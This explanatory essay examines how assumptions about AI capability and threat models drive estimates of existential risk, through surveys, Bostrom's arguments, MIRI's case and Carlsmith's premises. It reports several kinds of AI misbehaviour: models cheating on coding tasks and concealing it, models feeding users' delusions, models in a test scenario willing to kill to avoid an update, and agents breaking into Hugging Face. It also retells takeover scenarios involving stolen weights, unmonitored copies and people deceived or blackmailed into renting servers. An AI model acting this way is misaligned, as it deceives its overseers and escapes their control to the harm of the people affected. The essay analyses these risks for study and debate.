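# How assumptions about AI capability and threat models shape estimates of existential risk

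## Capability levels, threat models and existential outcomes

Estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are judgements of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. People in the field call such an estimate P(doom). It is a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Published estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, lists estimates taken from secondary sources. The lowest is Yann LeCun's, at less than 0.01%, and the highest is computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's, at 99.9%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, puts the risk at 20%.

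Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about how capable AI will become and how it would cause harm. People also use "doom" to mean different outcomes over different periods, which makes the disagreement look larger or smaller than it is.

### The range of published estimates

AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question asked how likely it is that AI progress will lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (wording from the 2023 round, as quoted in *Views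 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

The commentator Richard Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a survey of the same month, which he does not name. These fit the AI Impacts results, since 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%. On these figures, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, in some cases up to 100%. The sample has obvious weaknesses. Nine in ten invitees did not answer, and AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. The main question also sets no date, so respondents thinking about the next twenty years and those thinking about the next thousand are in effect answering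 different questions.

In the autumn of 2026, several people who have worked at the leading companies gave risk estimates, mostly for different events. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sees about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says the figure is not precise and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated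 slowdown, according to a note in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number and named a different outcome, warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

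The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a low estimate, a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of the century. It comes from a forecasting study that drew on 89 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

Journalists can easily misstate the time period when they repeat these estimates. "Within the next decade", said in September 2026, means by 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article says "this decade", which ends in 2030. The Irish Times attributes a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to a "whistleblower" from Anthropic. That appears to combine Hubinger's number with a remark by his former colleague Jacob Coxon, who had said on resigning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If the risk is the same each year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by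 the end of 2030 is nearly 2.5% a year.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in the same Irish Times article, concludes from the spread of estimates that forecasters are clueless and that we can learn little about the world from their predictions. She may well be right about the overall estimates. But people who disagree widely on the overall risk may still agree on some of its components, which is a reason to break the estimates down before dismissing them.

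### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment does not require anyone to die, and people might even be prosperous.

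These definitions depend mainly on permanence. A disaster that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could recover, whereas permanently losing the ability to overrule AI systems would be one, at least on this account, even if people lived comfortably. Someone might object that humanity could lose control and still keep its potential if it were well cared for. Forecasting cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

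A person's P(doom) can change by a large factor depending on which outcomes it counts, even if her expectations stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to extinction by 2100, 1% to a permanent collapse with survivors, and 8% to disempowerment without extinction or collapse. Her P(doom) is 3% if she counts only extinction and 12% if she counts all three outcomes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*.

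The effect appears in real answers from the forecasting study with the 0.38% figure for extinction. The same participants gave 2.1%, more than five times as much, to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population. That outcome must be at least as likely because it includes extinction. But a death threshold does not match the definition of existential catastrophe, since it also includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes disempowerment without bloodshed.

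Other studies define bad outcomes even more broadly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll in which experts put the chance at about one in three that the development of highly capable machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, a range that includes many outcomes short of extinction. In 2025 a panel of 272 experts, convened by two research groups at MIT, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade,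 did not seem unreasonable, and just afterwards mentions a 10% figure from the panel. Killing all humans would mean about eight thousand times as many deaths as the panel's threshold of one million.

### How capable AI becomes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. "AGI" in particular is loosely defined, which matters when an estimate depends on whether AGI arrives.

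In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, while only 5.9% said superintelligence does. The poll was small, but it shows that AGI can be defined loosely enough for some researchers to think it already exists.

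AI Impacts sets a much higher threshold, "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the December 2024 round, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. The gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the framing of the questions contribute to it.

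Even specialists define the terms inconsistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports a gap of more than 69 years between the two questions in an earlier round. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a far easier test than doing every task better and more cheaply.

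The most useful quantity for estimating risk is peak capability, the highest level of ability that AI reaches within the period the estimate covers. People easily confuse it with the date when AI reaches that level. Two people may both expect superintelligence this century, one in 2030 and the other in 2080. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 could be the same, but their estimates for the next ten years would be very different.

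The speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, can affect the risk even when the final level of capability is the same. Takeoff might last weeks or decades, and a fast one could leave people less time to notice a problem and correct it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in 2025. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is possible. They disagreed about when it would come, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from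 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

Another factor is breadth of deployment, meaning how widely people use AI and what they let it decide. A company might keep a very strong system in its laboratory while much weaker ones help run power grids and ministries. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them at a large enough scale or connect them to consequential decisions. If they are right, a low forecast of peak capability does not by itself justify a low forecast of risk.

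### Routes from capability to catastrophe

A threat model is a causal account of how AI would bring about a catastrophe. For a sudden disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain of steps: a hazardous activity has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and survivors fail to preserve or restore what they need. Each step requires its own argument, so strong evidence that AI could cause grave harm is still weak evidence that it could cause extinction. Disempowerment can happen without an acute disaster, as AI systems gain authority and human agency erodes until people can no longer take that authority back.

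Researchers who take AI risk seriously may have quite different scenarios in mind. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises an essay in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh ranked five by plausibility. He considered the most plausible to be a slow breakdown of society, accelerated by AI, through job losses, misinformation and polarisation. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all matter into them, came near the bottom. The AI Impacts respondents also worried about human misuse more often than about machines with goals of their own. For the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in the spread of false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. But these are ratings of concern, and a person can worry more about deepfakes while thinking that only a misaligned AI could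 end humanity.

A scenario combines a level of peak capability with a threat model. Four positions cover most of the debate:

- A single superintelligence emerges with goals that its developers did not intend, a failure known as misalignment, and it takes control of the world from humans who cannot stop it.
- Many AI systems at or near human level, none of them overwhelming on its own, together take control against human wishes.
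- No takeover happens, but people and institutions hand decisions to AI little by little until humans no longer steer their own future.
- AI remains limited, or spreads slowly enough for society to adapt, and the existential risk is small.

The sceptical position differs from the others because it is mainly a claim about capability and deployment. Sceptics need only think that AI will not get far enough along any route to catastrophe, or that people will have time to block it, so they do not have to favour a particular route.

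### From scenarios to an overall estimate

An overall estimate is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the probability of catastrophe within it. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every way things could go, including uneventful ones.

The second factor in each product is a conditional probability, the chance of an outcome if something else is true. Williams's reported 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so to turn it into an overall P(doom) he would need the chance of that, as well as the risk that remains if they act. Conditional figures can differ a good deal between scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.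 Two people who accept both figures could still reach different totals if one expects slow progress and the other rapid. Two people could also agree on a total of 10% for opposite reasons, if one thinks superintelligence is unlikely but almost always fatal and the other thinks it is nearly certain but usually survivable.

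## A single superintelligence with goals of its own

In the best-known argument that AI could end humanity, a single system becomes far more capable than people and pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in papers from 2003 onwards and at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he presented extinction as a danger to plan for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods.

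*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) summarizes the argument of Bostrom's book, though Petersen himself is more hopeful. In Bostrom's argument, a machine with human-level intelligence designs a better one, and so on, until the result is as far above us as we are above a mouse. There is no special reason to expect it to share our values. To get from there to extinction, the argument needs five claims: that ability does not stop at the human level, that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, that training does not reliably produce the goal developers want, and that a system far ahead of everyone else could take control.

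### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's most famous illustration is a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be completely arbitrary, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

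In this scenario, people die because a powerful AI has another use for the matter they are made of and the land and air they live on. Neither the AI nor any person is malicious. An AI can cause extinction through indifference to humans if it is powerful enough.

The paperclip story is not evidence that anyone will build such a machine, or that one system will pull ahead of all the others. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, points out that paperclips serve as the example because nobody is likely to give an AI that goal. Bostrom wrote only that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. Toby Walsh put the paperclip scenario near the bottom of his five, but even if he is right about that, he could still be wrong about the general argument.

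### Ability beyond the human level

The case that AI will not stall at roughly human ability rests partly on experience with narrower systems. MIRI's *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. The case also rests on hardware, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can often enlarge an AI just by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. An AI that is good at AI research could also help improve itself. Bostrom thought in 2003 that going from human level to superintelligence might take days.

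The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the view of intelligence behind this scenario. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines, and that every intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass humans.

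That seems a good enough answer on whether a barrier exists at the human level, but it does not address Pinker's point about experiments, which matters for speed. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself in three days, but an AI working on biology would have to wait for cells to grow.

### Almost any goal, and what most goals have in common

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against assuming that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to see that a goal such as making paperclips is pointless. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

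The thesis is hard to deny on that definition. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version implies that strange goals are likely, so someone who thinks that AI trained on human writing will absorb human values can fully accept the thesis. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical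 Disquisitions, 2014), a commentary on his book, points out that he similarly supposes that a superintelligence could have stable and overwhelming final goals, which does not show that it would.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is about means. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. He discusses five:

- Survival, since a machine that has been destroyed makes no paperclips.
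- Keeping its present goal, since a machine with a new goal would stop making them.
- Greater intelligence.
- Better technology.
- More resources.

An AI with a modest goal may keep using resources even after reaching it. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on using resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more. MIRI applies the same reasoning to people. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a human in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is a human who tries to switch the AI off.

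Some goals give an agent little reason to control everything. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions goals that are easy to satisfy completely and goals that concern only the near future. Bostrom adds that grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for doing so, or that competes with others of similar power. He says nobody fully understands how the reasoning applies when a superintelligence might have rivals. The paperclip maximiser story avoids this difficulty because the maximiser has no rivals.

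### Why training may produce the wrong goal

The argument has changed most on how an AI would come to have a bad goal. In 2003 Bostrom pictured programmers writing down the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Instead of writing down a goal, developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read from those numbers what, if anything, the system is aiming at.

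MIRI separates two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. Inner alignment is getting the system to adopt any chosen goal at all. Stories about careless wishes concern outer alignment. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem because developers are a long way from being able to give a system the goal they choose.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, but it might equally come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red in training, but they would lead a much more capable system with other options to behave very differently.

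Their main evidence that this happens is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception and are not eager to donate to sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares also polled people on whether they would pay a dollar for a million children worldwide to carry one of their chromosomes each, which in genetic terms is worth nearly 22,000 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

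Evolution is a poor guide to AI training in at least one respect, because no engineer oversaw it. Kraus (2025) raises this difference in his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. AI developers can stop training, devise difficult tests and change the process when they dislike the results. The analogy shows that selecting for an outcome need not produce a mind that wants it, but it can't show how often this will happen when people are watching and correcting.

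### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would have such a lead over all of humanity, and compare the contest to cavalry of 1825 facing a modern army. In a scenario that spans three chapters of their book, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a full superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. There is a large, separate dispute about whether intelligence gives that much power.

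Kraus finds points in the story where people could have stopped Sable. AI companies could guard the weights better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything the system writes. He also says that by the time a superintelligence appears, there may be billions of other highly competent AI agents that might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal to humans either, and that the agents might collude with each other and exclude humans. That could be just as fatal, but it would not be a takeover by a single system.

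The risk of takeover therefore depends a lot on how suddenly the leading system gets ahead. One commenter on *The Problem* at the online forum LessWrong thought takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with AI near human level before it became clearly superintelligent. This is one person's guess, but it shows how much an estimate can change while beliefs about AI's goals stay the same.

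### What would hold for weaker AI

Much of the argument applies to AI well short of superintelligence. Orthogonality covers less intelligent systems too, though Bostrom notes that a very simple mind might not have room for complicated goals. Training can go wrong at any level of ability, and so far all the direct evidence about trained AI comes from systems weaker than the one in the argument. Todd, in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, expects AI that excels at long-term goals to learn self-preservation as a side effect. This would happen even with a good goal, such as making scientific discoveries, because an AI that stays switched on can make more of them.

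A weaker system may have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it would lose a fight with humans, so cooperating or waiting would serve its goal better. In the single-system version, then, the claims that need superintelligence are that AI ability goes far beyond the human level and that one system gains a decisive advantage. Without them, a badly trained AI could still do a lot of damage, but it would probably not cause human extinction alone.

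Superintelligence also makes the training problem harder. When a weak system fails, its developers can study the failure and try again. MIRI thinks developers would have to align a superintelligence on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave nobody to correct it.

### Why some estimates approach certainty

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Soares gave the same conditions when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all.

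These figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving by present methods, which matters when comparing them with the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey. Respondents to that survey also had to allow for futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, or in which researchers first learn to build it safely. Someone who sees a 95% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives by present methods, and a 20% chance that it arrives that way, would see only a 19% chance of extinction by this route.

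Once a person grants the condition, most of the argument is already in place. Ability beyond the human level is true by assumption. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are mainly points about reasoning, and few opponents dispute them outright. That leaves the chance that the system has a goal incompatible with human survival, and the chance that it then defeats humanity. A person who gives 97% to each gets 94% for the two together, while a person who gives 70% to each gets 49%. (Yudkowsky distrusts sums of this kind and calls the error he sees in them the multiple-stage fallacy.)

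The high figures come from treating failure as the default. On this view, survival requires developers to hit a small target on the first attempt, in a system they do not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch, to running nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can outpace the operators, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one gap. If these comparisons hold, being unsure how AI works makes disaster more likely. Kraus thinks they are too selective to support so much confidence. He says that the predecessors of nuclear weapons were lethal explosives, while those of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

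Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a worldwide halt because they think superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, which is also why their estimate is high. If they are right, it would not help for the most careful company to build it first, and a single country that continued would be enough to cause the disaster. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

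In 2003, Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because someone would probably build it eventually and it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. But he assumed that careful designers could give it a friendly goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody currently can, and without that assumption there is little reason to hurry.

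Kraus's best reason for optimism is that AI could help solve the alignment problem before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution unaided would already be too dangerous to trust. They also doubt that methods tested on weaker systems would carry over, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will work near Mars. Kraus replies that they never clearly explain why the break between safe and dangerous systems should be so sharp. If AI becomes useful for this research long before it becomes hard to contain, an estimate of 90% looks too high.

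### Whether AI has wants

Many people's first objection is that a computer program does not want anything. Timothy Gowers used to make this objection. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He returned to the subject in 2026 after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day.

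Gowers sorts the arguments into layers, starting at the bottom with the objections that first come to mind, followed by the standard answers to them, the replies to those answers, and so on. He now places his earlier objections in the bottom layer. He found the book better than he had expected, but says he is still far too unsure to argue for any particular level of risk. He asks people who dismiss the danger for bottom-layer reasons to learn the standard answers and respond to them.

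Some critics still object to treating AI as an agent with goals. The Computational Complexity blog post on the book, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. TechCentral.ie's opinion piece *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* goes further and says that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind.

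The standard answer is that the argument does not depend on whether an AI has feelings. In *Learning to Want*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense. It defends its pieces, sets traps and would beat you whether or not it is conscious.

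An AI system can act on the world even if it only simulates thought. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. TechCentral.ie dismisses the episode as a simulation of thought combined with poor security at Hugging Face. The agents may only have simulated thought, but they still broke into the company's systems.

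A narrower version of the objection still stands, because the argument needs a system with persistent aims in the world at large. Stockfish has a goal only on the chessboard, and it does not resist being unplugged. Soares claims in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that persistent aims come with ability, because a system cannot complete long projects in a world full of surprises unless it keeps pursuing its target around each new obstacle. He adds that the system need not want the target it was trained on. A commenter on the LessWrong post disagreed, saying that people might build a system that is very good at working out which actions lead to which results, and that achieves long-run goals when asked, without any central part of it wanting those results. Such a system may be possible, but it may not be what companies sell, since they are trying to build AI that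 acts on its own over long periods.

### Whether trained systems are obedient

The other common objection starts from experience with current AI: most models do what their users ask most of the time. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an online essay of November 2025, makes this case well. The usual reply is that today's models have no reason to try to take over because they are too weak to succeed. But they are also too weak to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, unless developers train them to, and the essay says that nobody had ever seen them scheme to take over the world. It is therefore unclear why such plans would suddenly appear later.

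In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that truly cares about people and an AI with odd drives that happen to fit with helpfulness would behave alike in ordinary conditions. Telling them apart requires looking at unusual cases, where AIs often behave badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in ways that were harder to spot. ChatGPT has fed the delusions of mentally ill users even though it can explain, when asked, that doing so is harmful. In a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.

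The cases are not equally strong. A contrived scenario may reveal little about what a model would do outside it, and some of the worst behaviour on the list came from an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic says it improved before release. The cheating is better evidence because it happened in ordinary use, against the wishes of users and developers. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the essay appeared, is also better evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated it and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. They were not trying to seize power, but they did attack a real company in pursuit of an aim that nobody had given them.

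Together these cases make it hard to argue that training already produces dependable obedience, but they do not establish that the helpful behaviour hides a goal the AI will pursue once it is strong enough. Careless training that rewards passing tests would also explain the cheating, and developers might be able to fix that. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can only speculate about what drives present models, and that nobody knows how much those models have in common with a future superintelligence. If so, the behaviour of present models, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and an estimate above 90% has to rest mostly on theory.

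## Takeover by many AI systems at or near human level

Some people who fear an AI takeover think that systems about as able as skilled humans could carry it out if there were enough of them, people depended on them widely, and training had given them the wrong goals. This argument does not require AI to go far beyond the human level, or one system to gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

### Outnumbering people

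Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, gives the simplest version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks what would happen if AI systems with human-like abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would do so. He concludes that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He uses rough figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need, and assumes such AI arrives around 2036. By these figures, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, so whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run it for 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million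 copies running for a year each. Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Together they would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

These numbers are uncertain. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, the same training budget would pay for only 30 million. But Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions would give a larger number than his. He expects the population to grow in any case, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

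A takeover of this kind does not require AI systems to think faster than people, though speed would be an extra advantage. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano describes AI systems that are numerous, think very quickly and have seen far more data about their own fields than any human has, so people find it hard to follow what is happening in the world.

Karnofsky thinks that AIs planning a takeover would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate, since people could try to switch off their servers. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers and buying property for them, or make it look as if a company's machines were busy with the company's work. From a safe base they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computer systems. Keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single system good at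 hacking could copy itself onto enough servers to get started.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He suggests in a footnote that they could email each other, which shows that communication would be easy, but systems built by rival companies for different purposes might have different goals. His argument gives good reason to think that a large, united population of near-human AIs could defeat us, but no reason to expect such a population to exist.

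### Systems that fail together

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how many AI systems could turn against people at about the same time without having agreed to. The first part is about a slower loss of human influence.

Training may produce some systems that seek influence. They would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour may not help, since a system that seeks influence has a strong incentive to pass.

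Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to do so, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might be roughly doing the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that developers would get them almost every time even after a determined effort to avoid them.

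At first these systems would mostly be useful, but a few would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, for example, or an automated law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to decommission it. If people dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could prompt a larger response. Meanwhile they would hand more and more work to machines, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once.

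As long as people can recover from a failure, a system that misbehaves will probably lose whatever influence it has. Once they can't, it may do better by grabbing influence during a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off the first failures, which would add to the disruption and cause others. The systems would not need to conspire, just as depositors in a bank run don't, because each depositor has a reason to withdraw money once the others do. Afterwards people would be left with influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano adds that the same thing could happen without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

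This partly fills the gap in Karnofsky's argument, because systems facing the same change in incentives could act together without a shared plan. But influence-seeking would have to be common among the systems that society relied on, and Christiano does not quantify that. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is the share of humanity's potential he expects to be lost, so it is not directly comparable with a probability of takeover.

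### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed estimate for this kind of scenario comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy. He does not assume a fast takeoff or a single dominant system. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
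- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is good enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people.

An APS system can consist of many smaller systems working together, and it does not need to be superintelligent or match people at everything. Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities to get his estimate.

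| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
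| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

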